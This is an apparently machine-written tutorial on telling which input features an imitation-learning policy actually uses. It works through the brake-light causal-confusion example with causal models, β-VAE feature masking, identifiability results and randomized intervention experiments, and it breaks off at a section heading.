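# Testing which inputs a policy uses: interventions on learned features and conditional-independence tests

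## What it means for an input to influence an action

A policy is a rule that turns observations into actions. A human driver uses one to decide when to press a pedal based on what they see, and a neural network can use one to turn camera images into motor commands. In current robotics the policy is often a vision-language-action model, which *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) defines as a learned map from image patches and the words of an instruction to an action. An observation holds many features, which are quantities computable from it, such as the position of an object or the state of a lamp. Many features correlate with the action, but only some affect it. A feature that correlates with the action without affecting it is called a nuisance feature.

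The difference matters most in imitation learning, where engineers train a policy on an expert's demonstrations. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, uses recorded pairs of observations and expert actions to train a network to predict the action from the observation, then lets the network act. Training rewards only accurate prediction, so it does not favour features that influenced the expert over nuisance features that predict the action equally well. Relying on nuisance features instead of those that influenced the expert is usually called causal confusion, after *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019).

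De Haan and colleagues give the example of a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network that sees both the road and the dashboard learns to brake when the light is on. With the dashboard covered, the same network learns to brake for pedestrians and drives well, so the extra information made it a worse driver. De Haan and colleagues reproduced this pattern in control tasks and video games, and recent work reports similar failures. *PerturBot* (Liu, Sima and colleagues, 2026) describes robot policies that lift a gripper which has closed on nothing, or that carry out the operation that training paired with a familiar noun even after the verb has changed. Removing the misleading input does not always help. In the drone controller of *Aero-VPA* (2026), the network copied its last velocity command, and when the designers withheld the command, it relied on the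 measured velocity instead.

### The brake light in numbers

In a toy version of the trap, time runs in steps. If a pedestrian is in front of the car, they are still there at the next step with probability 0.9. If the road is empty, a pedestrian appears at the next step with probability 0.025. In the long run a pedestrian is present 20% of the time, because 0.2 is the only share that stays the same from one step to the next: 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.025 × 0.8 = 0.2. The expert brakes exactly when a pedestrian is present, and the light shows whether the driver braked at the previous step. Braking does not affect the pedestrians.

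| Light | Pedestrian | Share of recorded steps | Expert | Network that copies the light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | present | 0.18 | brakes | brakes |
| on | absent | 0.02 | does not brake | brakes |
| off | present | 0.02 | brakes | does not brake |
| off | absent | 0.78 | does not brake | does not brake |

The light predicts braking very well. The expert brakes in 90% of the steps with the light on (0.18 / 0.20) and 2.5% of the steps with it off (0.02 / 0.80). A network that copied the light would match the expert on 0.18 + 0.78 = 96% of the recorded steps, against 80% for a network that never braked. It would miss the first step after every pedestrian arrives, when braking matters most, but would still score 96% on held-out recordings.

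Now suppose somebody sets the light by hand at each step, according to a coin toss. The expert still watches the road and brakes with probability 0.2, whichever way the coin falls. Switching the light on therefore doesn't change the probability of braking, although seeing it on when nobody has set it raises that probability to 0.9.

Put the copier in charge of the car and the 96% is gone, because the light now shows the copier's own previous action. If the light starts off, the copier does not brake, so the light stays off, so the copier does not brake at the next step either, and it drives on through every pedestrian. (If the light starts on, the car never moves.)

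### Structural causal models and interventions

A structural causal model turns the story into equations. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, build one from four parts: background variables from outside the model, the variables inside it, one equation for each inside variable, and a probability distribution over the background variables. Each equation gives a variable as a function of its direct causes and some background noise. Write H for the pedestrian, A for braking and L for the light, with 1 for present or on and 0 otherwise. The expert's car then has these equations:

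- Hₜ = 1 if Uₜ < 0.9 (when Hₜ₋₁ = 1) or if Uₜ < 0.025 (when Hₜ₋₁ = 0), and otherwise 0
- Lₜ = Aₜ₋₁
- Aₜ = Hₜ

Uₜ is a fresh random number between 0 and 1 at each step. In each equation, the right-hand side produces the left, and not the reverse. Drawing an arrow from each variable on the right to the variable on the left gives the causal graph, and each arrow is a causal edge. An edge allows influence but does not guarantee it, as Bareinboim and colleagues point out, because a function may not depend on one of its arguments. The firm assumptions are the missing arrows, and in this model the whole claim about the expert is that no arrow runs from Lₜ to Aₜ.

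An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves every other equation unchanged. The intervention do(Lₜ = 1) removes Lₜ = Aₜ₋₁ but keeps Aₜ = Hₜ, so P(Aₜ = 1 | do(Lₜ = 1)) = 0.2, while P(Aₜ = 1 | Lₜ = 1) = 0.9. The new value can also be drawn from a chosen distribution, as in the coin toss. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses this variant. All this assumes causal consistency, which means that setting the light to "on" has one well-defined result, the same as when the light comes on by itself. This assumption is safer for a lamp than for a patch of pixels.

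Deploying the copier is also an intervention, but on a different equation. It replaces Aₜ = Hₜ with Aₜ = Lₜ. Then Lₜ = Aₜ₋₁ = Lₜ₋₁, so the light never changes.

### Why the light and the brake go together

Light and braking share a cause. A pedestrian at the previous step made the expert brake, which lit the lamp, and the same pedestrian is probably still there. A common cause of two variables is a confounder. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) gives this reading of the example, with the road hazard as the common cause, while de Haan and colleagues take the whole previous state and action together as the confounder. In the graph, the connection is a single path:

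Lₜ ← Aₜ₋₁ ← Hₜ₋₁ → Hₜ → Aₜ

The expert brakes at every step with a pedestrian present, whether the light is on or off, and never brakes when the road is empty. So L and A are conditionally independent given H, meaning that once H is known, also knowing L does not help predict A. The conditioning set is the set of variables held fixed in such a comparison, here only H.

D-separation is a mechanical rule for reading these independences off a graph. Applying it means checking whether the conditioning set blocks each path between two variables somewhere along its length, regardless of which way the arrows point. The arrows at each intermediate variable on a path can be arranged in three ways.

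- In a chain, I → M → J, the path is open until M enters the conditioning set. Aₜ₋₁ and Hₜ are the middles of chains on the path above.
- In a fork, I ← M → J, the same holds. Hₜ₋₁ is the middle of a fork.
- In a collider, I → M ← J, it is the other way round. The path is blocked until M, or something M causes, enters the conditioning set.

Suppose the car slows whenever the driver brakes or the road climbs, which makes slowing a collider (a common effect of the two). The road climbs 20% of the time, independently of the braking. Over all steps, the slope gives no information about the brake. Among the steps in which the car slows, the driver must be braking if the road is flat, but on a climb the probability of braking is 0.2, the same as over all steps. An investigator who conditions on every available variable can therefore create a dependence between two unrelated variables.

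A conditioning set d-separates X and Y if it blocks every path between them. X and Y are then independent given that set in every distribution that fits the graph. Bareinboim and colleagues state only that if some path stays open, X and Y are dependent given the set in at least one distribution that fits. To conclude from an independence in the data that the graph has no open path, one must also assume faithfulness.

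With the right conditioning set, one can sometimes compute the result of an intervention without performing it. The adjustment formula does this for the light:

P(A = 1 | do(L = 1)) = Σₕ P(A = 1 | L = 1, H = h) P(H = h) = 1 × 0.2 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.2

The formula weights the cases with and without a pedestrian by their overall shares, 0.2 and 0.8. Ordinary conditioning would instead use their shares among steps with the light on, 0.9 and 0.1. We can therefore compute the right answer from the recordings, but only if they include the pedestrian and we already trust the graph.

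### Direct and total effects

"Influence" can still mean either a total effect or a direct effect. In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, Pearl (2013) defines the total effect of X on Y as the change in Y when one changes X and lets everything downstream follow, and the direct effect as the change in Y when one changes X and holds every other variable fixed. For example, setting Hₜ₋₁, the presence of a pedestrian one step ago, to 1 instead of 0 raises the probability of braking now from 0.025 to 0.9, a total effect of 0.875. The direct effect, with Hₜ held fixed, is zero because the expert reacts to whoever is in front of the car now.

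In one of Pearl's examples, the court in a discrimination case asks whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had been the same. This question concerns a direct effect. Similarly, "the policy uses this feature" normally means that the feature has a direct effect on the policy's action.

Whether changing an input changes the action can depend on the values at which the other inputs are held. Pearl's controlled direct effect fixes the other variables Z at a chosen z and compares two values of X, giving E(Y under x and z) − E(Y under x* and z). His natural direct effect leaves Z at whatever value it would have had under the reference value x*. In his example, a patient takes aspirin only when treated, and the treatment works only together with aspirin. The natural direct effect of the treatment is zero for this patient,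 but the controlled direct effect with aspirin fixed at a dose is not. Similarly, a driving policy that brakes harder in the rain, but only for pedestrians, will show no response to rain on an empty road. Pearl counts X as having a controlled direct effect if changing X makes a difference at any setting of the other variables, so an experiment at one setting can show that a feature has an effect but cannot show that it has none.

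An effect can also run along one particular path. Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, put two trained agents in a small grid world where a reward lies behind a door, sometimes closed, and a key lies in the room. Both agents nearly always get the reward. When the experimenters closed the door, both fetched the key with probability 0.998. When they opened it, agent A fetched the key with probability 0.513 and agent B with probability 0.996, so only A's key-fetching depends on the door. Chaining the door's effect on the key with the key's effect on the reward gave 0.978 − 0.744 = 0.234 for A, and about 0.001 for B. The 0.234 is how much less likely A would be to get the reward if it skipped the key that often when the door might turn out to be closed. A doesn't actually lose this much, because it skips the key mainly when the door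 is open. The plain comparison of 0.998 with 0.513 is easier to interpret as evidence that A's behaviour depends on the door.

### The expert's inputs and the network's inputs

People often confuse the inputs the expert used while making the recordings with the inputs a given trained network uses. In the brake light example, the light had no effect on the expert but is the only input that affects the network trained to copy the expert. An engineer can learn what a policy ought to depend on from the inputs the expert used, but to find out whether her network depends on them, she has to determine which inputs the network uses. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* is about what caused the expert's actions, while *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) models the trained policy itself as a causal graph, with an edge to the action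 from each observation dimension that directly influences it.

Déletang and colleagues tested the second question with agents that walked through a T-shaped maze with a reward pill at the left or right end and a floor of sand or grass. Agent A had trained only in mazes that paired sand with a left-hand pill or grass with a right-hand pill, while agent B had trained in all four combinations. In the two kinds of maze that A had trained in, each agent went left with probability 0.996 when the pill was on the left. The experimenters then placed the pill at random without changing the floor. Agent B still went left for a left-hand pill with probability 0.996, but agent A did so with probability 0.536, close to chance. Observing the agents only in the mazes familiar to both could not have distinguished them, because the floor type there always matched the pill's position.

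Researchers in explainable AI, who try to credit a model's output to its inputs, have argued over a similar pair of questions. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) holds that the credit must come from setting inputs, and that methods based on observing them rest on a misconception. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) replies that the choice depends on the purpose. Suppose a good network brakes for pedestrians and has no connection to the light. Observing that the light is on still raises the network's expected output from 0.2 to 0.9, so a method based on observation credits the light, which describes the data accurately but not the network. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the dispute is still open, mainly because setting inputs one at a time gives a model combinations that never occur in the data. This is a fair concern about how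 to intervene, but it is hard to see how observation alone could be the right standard for what a given network uses.

### What the investigator can touch

An investigator who has only recorded behaviour can compute conditional probabilities but needs assumptions to infer effects from them. This is usually the case with a human expert. Recorded behaviour can also be inadequate for studying a network. In a log of the deployed copier, the light and the brake are off at every step, and no test can find a dependence between two quantities that never vary.

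Controlling the starting state provides further evidence about which inputs influence an expert's actions. Pfrommer and colleagues consider it impractical to intervene on the expert's observations, but note that an investigator can usually choose how an episode begins. For example, the investigator can start some episodes with a pedestrian at the kerb and others without one, and record what the expert does next.

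Choosing the inputs freely gives a far stronger test, and it is easy to do with a network. An engineer can edit an image to turn the light on or off and compare the network's outputs. Testing an expert this way requires the expert to respond to arbitrary situations. De Haan and colleagues note that setting the light and watching the driver would show whether the light influences the driver's actions, but that it may be impossible to put a human driver into the dangerous scenes that a half-trained policy encounters.

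Hidden activations, the numbers a network computes between input and output, can be inspected only when the policy is a network. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) points out that decoding information from a robot model does not establish that the model uses it to guide the action. The copier's early layers, for example, might well carry a usable picture of the pedestrian even if that picture does not affect its actions. Changing the activations does test use, and the same paper cites work that cuts off the route by which instructions reach the part of a model that produces actions.

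### Null hypotheses and the two kinds of error

Most of these comparisons use finite samples, so their results are statistical. The null hypothesis is the default claim that the investigator tries to reject. Here, it is that a feature and the action are independent, given the conditioning set if there is one. A false positive is rejecting a true null hypothesis, which can leave a nuisance feature among the policy's inputs. A false negative is failing to reject a false one, which can lead an engineer to hide a feature that the expert needed.

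Tests can easily produce false negatives. In the toy example, 49% of twenty-step recordings contain no pedestrian (0.8 × 0.975¹⁹) and therefore no braking, so no test can detect the pedestrian's role from them. A test's power is the probability that it detects a dependence of a given size at a given sample size. A test is consistent if its power approaches one as the sample grows.

With enough data, a test of whether the brake light and braking are independent will correctly reject the null hypothesis, because the two are dependent. The mistake, which is neither a false positive nor a false negative, is to conclude from this dependence that the light influences braking. The null hypothesis is true only if the test also conditions on the pedestrian, and only then would rejecting it be a false positive.

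## From raw observations to features that can be tested

The brake-light example treated the light and the pedestrian as variables that were already available. A camera supplies only a grid of pixel values, which an investigator has to turn into features before she can test them.

Testing individual pixels does not work. Suppose the light covers 50 pixels and a network brakes when their average brightness is above one half. When the light is on, blacking out one pixel lowers the average from 1 to 0.98, so the network still brakes. The same happens with each of the other 49, so every pixel looks unused even though the network's decision depends only on these 50. A conditional-independence test also fails, because each pixel adds no information once the other 49 are known. Pixels also have no fixed meaning. The one at the centre of the frame may show a pedestrian's coat now and bare road a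 second later.

Images also have far too many pixels to test every combination. A mask is a choice of which features to hide from the policy, so n features have 2ⁿ possible masks. The 30 features that de Haan and colleagues extracted from frames of the video game Pong have about a billion masks. If each pixel of a 64 × 64 image is a feature, the number of masks has more than 1,200 digits.

### Encoders, decoders and the β-VAE

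An autoencoder consists of two networks trained together, an encoder that compresses an image into a short vector and a decoder that reconstructs the image from that vector. Each coordinate of the vector is called a latent dimension, or latent. In a disentangled representation, each latent carries one underlying factor of variation, such as the height of the ball, so it can serve as a feature. A variational autoencoder (VAE) adds noise to each latent. The encoder outputs a mean μᵢ and a standard deviation σᵢ for each latent zᵢ, and the decoder receives zᵢ = μᵢ + σᵢε, where ε is a fresh draw from a standard normal distribution.

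De Haan and colleagues used a variant called the β-VAE, and so did Pfrommer and colleagues. Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, write the quantity that its training maximises as

L = E[log p(x|z)] − β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

Here x is the image, q(z|x) is the distribution that the encoder outputs for it, and E is the average over draws of z from q. The first term is high when the decoder reconstructs the image accurately. In the second term, p(z) is the prior, a fixed reference distribution in which all latents are independent standard normals, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. For a single latent it equals ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). This is zero when the encoder outputs μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image, which makes the latent pure noise. With μ = 1, the divergence is 0.82 nats at σ =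 0.5 and 2.31 nats at σ = 0.1 (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The second term therefore penalizes precise latents, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

At β = 1 this is the ordinary VAE. A higher β makes the encoder's distributions for different images overlap more, so the decoder confuses images more often. Burgess and colleagues argue that reconstruction error is then lowest when similar images lie close together in the latent space, because confusing similar images adds little error. They also hypothesise that the latents line up with the real factors because some factors help the reconstruction more than others and so are worth encoding more precisely. The encoder's noise is independent across latents, so the encoder can vary the precision only from one latent to the next, which favours giving each factor its own latent.

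One demonstration of the effect used images of a single blob on a black canvas, which have two factors, the blob's horizontal and vertical position. A VAE with β = 1 spread these two factors over four latents, and a small step along a latent sometimes made the blob jump. A β-VAE with β = 150 used two latents, and the blob moved smoothly.

The drawback is lost detail. *FAVAE* (2019) splits the KL term, averaged over the images, into three parts: the mutual information between image and latents, the total correlation (how dependent the latents are on one another), and the distance of each latent's own distribution from the prior. Only the total correlation penalty encourages the latents to be independent, but β multiplies all three parts. Reducing the mutual information removes information that the decoder needs.

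Details that affect few pixels tend to disappear first. Burgess and colleagues gave a model the true factors behind dSprites, a set of white shapes that vary in position, size, shape and rotation, and slowly raised the number of nats it could use to encode them from 0.5 to 25. Below 5 nats, the model encoded only position. The redrawn images had the right size at 7.3 nats, the right shape at 15.4 and the right rotation at 23.8. A brake light a few pixels wide would be encoded late, however strongly it influences the policy.

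Newer versions of the β-VAE adjust the same parts of its loss. For example, *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026) penalises the KL term's distance from a target capacity C and adds a further penalty with weight γ. When C and γ are both zero, the loss reduces to that of the β-VAE.

### Hiding a feature with a mask

Pfrommer and colleagues hide features in four steps. They encode the image, set the masked latents to zero, decode the result, and pass the redrawn image to the policy:

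action = f(decode(¬m ⊙ encode(image)))

The mask m has a 1 for each hidden latent, ¬m swaps its ones and zeros, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. If the latents are (0.8, −1.2, 0.5) and the mask is (0, 0, 1), the decoder receives (0.8, −1.2, 0). The policy f then trains on the images the decoder produces, while the encoder and decoder stay fixed.

Zero is the mean of the prior, so it stands for a typical value and not for absence. If the third latent holds the brightness of the lamp, a zero may well produce a half-lit lamp. This does no harm, provided the lamp looks the same in every frame. De Haan and colleagues leave out the decoder and give the policy the latents directly. They append the mask, so that the network can distinguish a hidden latent from one that happens to be zero. (In their notation a 1 marks a visible feature.)

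A decoder is still useful for checking a mask by eye. De Haan and colleagues overlaid the previous action on the Pong screen as a small digit, then searched for the right mask, which marked some latents as nuisances. They replaced those latents with random draws from the prior and decoded the result. The ball and paddles stayed as they were, while the digit changed or became unreadable. When they instead replaced an equal number of latents picked at random, the ball and paddles changed too.

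### When a latent mixes a cause with a nuisance

This procedure works only if the latents separate the factors. Let c be the feature that moves the expert and n a nuisance feature. The two are independent with variance 1, and the action is A = c. Suppose the encoder returns

z₁ = (c + n)/√2 and z₂ = (c − n)/√2

The new axes lie at 45 degrees to the old ones. No information is lost, since c = (z₁ + z₂)/√2. But all the variances are 1, so each latent's correlation with the action equals its covariance, 1/√2 ≈ 0.71. Tests will show that the action depends on both latents, and neither latent carries only the nuisance.

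Masking one of the two latents makes things worse, because a policy needs both to ignore the nuisance n completely. With z₁ hidden, the best linear prediction of the action is z₂/√2 = (c − n)/2, which explains only half the variance of the action and responds to n as strongly as to c.

De Haan and colleagues tried this on MountainCar, a standard control task in which a car with a weak engine has to rock its way out of a valley. The policy's input was three numbers, two for the car's state and one for its previous action, the nuisance variable. In the entangled version, they multiplied this vector by a fixed random rotation. They then searched for the best mask, either by running masked policies and comparing rewards or by querying the expert for its actions.

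| How they chose the mask | Budget | Reward, disentangled | Reward, entangled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy execution | 30 episodes | −137 | −145 |
| Expert queries | 20 queries | −140 | −165 |

In the usual version of the task, each step subtracts one point, so the rotation made the car about 8 steps slower in the first case and 25 in the second. The algebra predicts this direction. But De Haan and colleagues give no error bars and describe only one rotation, so the gap of 8 is weak evidence by itself.

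### Why images alone cannot settle the axes

A better training method would not reliably find the right axes from the images alone. If c and n are independent standard normals, then so are z₁ and z₂. A decoder that starts from z₁ and z₂ can undo the rotation and produce the same images, with the same frequencies, as one that starts from c and n.

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that the problem arises for any two or more independent factors whose distribution has a density, not only for normal ones. If z is the vector of factors, there are infinitely many invertible maps f for which f(z) has the same distribution as z, although every coordinate of f(z) depends on every coordinate of z. One can build such a map by converting each factor to a standard normal, rotating, and converting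 back. A method that learns only from images cannot distinguish z from f(z), so its latents must be entangled with respect to at least one of them.

The theorem covers arbitrary data, so it does not rule out success on particular data. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that real data may have structure that the right assumptions can exploit, but these assumptions must concern both the model and the data. The β-VAE relies on one such assumption, that factors contribute unequally to the reconstruction. The assumption helps little when two factors contribute equally, as horizontal and vertical position did in the dSprites experiment.

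In practice, the quality of the learned features depended heavily on chance. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods, seven data sets, six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds. The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the seed. Two runs of the same code can therefore produce usable features in one case and useless ones in the other, and no score computed without labels reliably identified the good runs. So an investigator needs some frames with known factors, at least to choose an encoder.

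A further problem affects imitation learning in particular. Locatello and colleagues found that a stronger penalty made the noisy latents less correlated, but with nearly every method it made their means more correlated. De Haan and colleagues use these means as their features.

The other problem is that the prior treats the factors as independent. In the brake-light recordings, the light and the pedestrian share 0.34 nats of mutual information, so an encoder would be penalized for correctly giving each its own latent. Recording the car while it brakes at random would remove this penalty, because the light would then depend only on the previous random braking decision and be independent of pedestrians. Pfrommer and colleagues train their encoder on recordings of a random policy. De Haan and colleagues mix expert and random recordings, though their stated reason is to cover states that the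 expert never visits.

### What interventions and paired images can recover

Researchers in causal representation learning drop the assumption that the latent factors are independent. They assume that a structural causal model generates the factors and an unknown mixing function turns them into images, and they ask what data would be enough to recover both the model and the function. The order and scale of the latents always remain arbitrary, but this doesn't matter for a mask over them.

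*Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (Squires, Seigal and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example of what can go wrong. Let ε₁ and ε₂ be independent noise terms with variance 1.

- In model A, Z₂ = ε₂ and Z₁ = −Z₂ + ε₁, so Z₂ is a cause of Z₁. The observations are X₁ = −2Z₁ + 2Z₂ and X₂ = 2Z₁ − Z₂.
- In model B, Z₁ = ε₁ and Z₂ = ε₂, with no causal link. The observations are X₁ = −2Z₁ + 4Z₂ and X₂ = 2Z₁ − 3Z₂.

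Substituting the noise gives X₁ = −2ε₁ + 4ε₂ and X₂ = 2ε₁ − 3ε₂ in both models. They still agree after an intervention that reduces the variance of Z₂ to a quarter. Replacing Z₁ with fresh noise of variance 1 separates them, because the variance of X₁ is then 4 + 4 = 8 in model A and 4 + 16 = 20 in model B. Squires and colleagues prove that for linear models one perfect intervention on each latent, which cuts the latent off from all its causes, is sufficient and, in the worst case, necessary.

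Identifying the latents requires more when the mixing is nonlinear. von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, show that with two latents, observational data and one perfect intervention on each latent suffice, barring finely tuned coincidences. For more than two latents, their guarantee uses two different perfect interventions on each. The investigator must know how many latents there are, but not which one each intervention targeted. The paper also assumes faithfulness and a smooth, invertible mixing that is the same in every data set.

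*General Identifiability and Achievability for Causal Representation Learning* (2023) also requires two interventions per latent, but it does not require knowing which two data sets share a target. Its algorithm worked on synthetic data, where the main obstacle was estimating how an intervention changes the slope of the log-density. According to *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (2022), fixing a latent at one constant value constrains the representation only locally, so when little is known about the mixing, recovery requires several values per latent and is approximate.

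For the brake-light car, the general result would require recordings in which someone sets the lamp regardless of the brake, and others in which someone places pedestrians regardless of who was there before, each in two different ways. The invertibility condition fails if a van hides a pedestrian. An investigator who can control the lamp this well could instead show the resulting recordings to the policy and see whether it brakes. The theory seems most useful for applying features learned in a controlled setting to recordings that nobody controlled.

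*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) argues that identifiability does not imply interventional validity. Even if the recovered latents are correct up to order and scale, real actions may not change them in the way the model's interventions do.

Another source of information is paired images, which show a scene before and after a change to one or a few factors, with everything else the same. Liu, Alahi and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Triplet*, point out that keeping all the remaining noise fixed makes the second image a counterfactual. Such pairs are rare outside a simulator because the camera moves and objects block one another.

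One benchmark asks a model to name the action that happened between two images. A standard network was right 96% of the time on familiar combinations of action and object, but only 36% of the time on new ones. The object could also be predicted from the network's internal summary of the action with about 87% accuracy, so the network had probably learned to guess the action from the object. Adding a penalty that favours small changes between the two images raised accuracy on new combinations to 47%, though with a reported spread of 18 points.

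An agent's own actions provide a cruder signal. *Disentangled (Un)Controllable Features* (Kooi, Hoogendoorn and Francois-Lavet, 2022) trains one group of latents to be predictable from the current state and the action, and another to be predictable from its own past without the action. In a maze, the agent's position went into the first group and the walls into the second. In the brake-light car, this method would separate the controllable lamp from the uncontrollable pedestrian, but it would also group the lamp with the car's speed, which is controllable too and which a good driver takes into account.

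### Simulator variables, object slots and sparse autoencoders

A simulator avoids most of these difficulties because it already stores named variables, such as the state of the lamp. The investigator changes one variable, renders the scene again and shows it to the policy. This method limits her to features the programmers chose to name, and a shadow that the policy relies on may have no variable. A good simulator, where one exists, is still the best starting point, and it also supplies the labelled frames needed to check a learned encoder.

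Object-centric encoders output a separate vector, called a slot, for each object in the scene, and masking a slot removes the whole object. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, models that were given the correct objects or factors did far better than models with ordinary distributed features, but methods that had to discover this structure struggled. Liu and colleagues also consider it unclear when an object counts as a causal variable. A slot for the dashboard, for instance, would contain both the brake light and the speedometer, so masking it could show that the policy uses the dashboard but not which part.

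Sparse autoencoders find features in the policy's activations instead of in the image. They learn a large dictionary of directions and reconstruct each activation vector from a few of them, because training penalises using many at once. Each direction serves as a feature, and an investigator can change one without redrawing an image.

Here the extra assumption is sparsity instead of independence, but it can also fail to separate the pedestrian from the light in the brake-light recordings. Suppose the activations contain one direction for the pedestrian and one for the light, each active in 20% of the steps, with both active together in 18%. A dictionary with these two features has 0.4 active features per step on average. A dictionary with the three features "both", "pedestrian only" and "light only" has 0.18 + 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.22 and rebuilds the activations equally well. The sparsity penalty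 therefore favours the second dictionary, in which switching off the most common feature removes the pedestrian and the light together.

### How bad features distort a test

Entangled features make a nuisance look like a cause, even when the axes are only slightly rotated. With axes 10 degrees off, the latent that is almost entirely nuisance still has a correlation of 0.17 with the action, which a test will detect with a large enough sample. Intervening on that latent also wrongly suggests that the nuisance affects the action, because the intervention moves the cause a little.

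Splitting one factor over several latents can have the opposite effect. If two latents both carry c, each correlates with the action, but neither adds information about the action once the other is known. An investigator who hides every latent that fails a conditional test would hide both and lose the cause, as with the 50 pixels of the lamp. Hiding one latent at a time can also mislead her, because a policy trained without one can rely on the other.

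The effect of a missing factor depends on which factor it is. If the encoder drops the pedestrian, the test can't condition on the pedestrian, and even a correctly executed test will falsely indicate that the light influences the expert.

If the encoder drops the light instead, the decoder might draw the lamp as unlit in every frame. A network that brakes only when the lamp is lit would then never brake, whichever latents the investigator changed, and would appear to use none of them. She can catch this by running the network on both the expert's original frames and the redrawn ones. It brakes in 20% of the original frames and none of the redrawn ones.

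## Changing a feature and watching the action

When the policy is a program, an analyst can change one feature of its input, leave the rest alone and see whether the action changes. Some questions can be answered this way without statistics.

### When one pair of inputs is enough

Suppose the policy is deterministic, so the same input always gives the same action. Take two inputs that differ only in the brake light. If the network brakes for one and not for the other, the light influences the action, and a sample of two has proved it. (It is worth running the unchanged input twice first, because some networks give slightly different outputs on repeated runs.)

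Proving that a feature never affects the action would require testing every setting of the other features. If 300 randomly drawn settings show no change, the analyst can say with 95% confidence that the feature matters in fewer than about 1% of the settings she draws from, because a feature that mattered in 1% of them would show no change in all 300 draws with probability 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. A policy that reacts to rain only when a cyclist is overtaking a bus could easily show no change in any of the 300. Estimating the typical size of an effect also requires sampling, since it varies from scene to scene.

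Other policies choose their actions partly at random. Two runs on the same input may then differ by chance, so the analyst tests whether the feature changes the distribution of actions. If the policy is a program, the analyst can usually keep the random numbers the same across runs. Déletang and colleagues write both the agent and its environment as deterministic functions of a random seed. They can then rewind an episode, change one thing and run it again with the same seed, so that any difference comes from the change.

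Fixing the random seed can show that a feature changes individual actions even when it doesn't change their probabilities. For example, a policy might toss a fair coin and brake on heads if the light is on, but on tails if it is off. With the coin toss fixed, switching the light always changes the action. But the policy brakes half the time either way, so the light doesn't affect the probability of braking. An engineer who wants to know how often the car brakes needs to use a new seed for each run.

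### Running the experiment

To test the brake light, the analyst picks a scene for each trial and tosses a coin to decide whether the light is on. She decides what happens to the other features, records the action, and compares the actions with the light on to those with it off. Because the coin toss doesn't depend on the scene, the pedestrians, weather and any conditions she never thought of differ between the two groups only by chance. If the action is to brake or not, she compares two proportions. For a steering angle, she should compare the whole distributions, because a feature could make a policy swerve left half the time and right the other half, which leaves the average at zero.

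Holding the other features fixed measures the direct effect, and letting them change in response measures the total effect. Suppose the analyst switches the light on for a single step in the toy example, where the copier brakes when the light is on. The copier brakes at that step, which is the direct effect. If she then lets the episode run, braking turns the light on at the next step, so the copier brakes again and keeps braking to the end. Comparing whole episodes, for instance by how many end in success, mixes the policy's response to the changed feature with the later effects of its actions. Letting the other features respond can also hide a direct effect if the later effects cancel it.

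Verma and Srivastava (2021), in *Learning Causal Models of Autonomous Agents using Interventions*, call an intervention hard if it sets only its target, and soft if other variables change too. Sometimes the analyst can only make a soft intervention, as when moving a cup in a real kitchen also moves its shadow.

### The grass-sand maze

Déletang and colleagues ran a small but complete experiment of this kind in a T-shaped maze. Agent A had trained with floor and pill always matched, and agent B with all four combinations. For each run, the experimenters picked one of A's two training mazes at random, decided at random whether to switch the pill to the other end, and recorded where the agent finished. They also randomized the floor in the same way. They based their estimates on 1,000 rollouts (complete runs from start to finish).

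| Probability of going | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| left, when the pill is seen on the left | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| right, when the pill is seen on the right | 0.987 | 0.996 |
| left, when the pill is placed on the left | 0.536 | 0.996 |
| right, when the pill is placed on the right | 0.473 | 0.996 |
| left, when the floor is set to the "left" type | 0.996 | 0.515 |
| right, when the floor is set to the "right" type | 0.987 | 0.497 |

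The "left" type is the floor paired with left-hand pills in A's training. The original table lists it as grass, but in the text A trains with sand on the left, so the labels are probably swapped. The size of the effect is the same either way.

Agent A's 0.536 arises because A followed the floor almost perfectly and the floor agreed with the pill in about half the mazes, not because A wavered. Similarly, B's 0.515 arises because B followed the pill, which lay on the left about half the time. B may never have missed, since Déletang and colleagues started each estimate from a flat prior, which amounts to adding one imaginary run to each outcome and keeps even a perfect record below 1. If the rollouts split evenly over the four combinations of floor and pill, 250 left turns out of 250 give 251/252 = 0.996.

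The adjustment formula shows where recordings from the two familiar mazes fall short. For placing the pill on the left, it reads:

P(left | do(pill left)) = Σ_f P(left | floor f, pill left) P(floor f)

In those recordings, one of the two floors never occurs with a left-hand pill, so one of the two terms has no data behind it. This violates positivity, the requirement that every value of the feature have some probability at every setting of the others. *WhatIf* (2026), a paper on predicting the effects of a robot's actions, makes the same point about actions, that a policy that always acts the same way in a given situation provides no evidence about the alternatives. A flat prior would set the missing term to ½, and the formula would then return about (1 + ½)/2 = 0.75 for both agents. This is wrong for both A and B, and even a million more recordings would not change it.

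### Four places to intervene

An analyst can change the brake light in the world, in the image, in a latent that she then decodes, or inside the policy.

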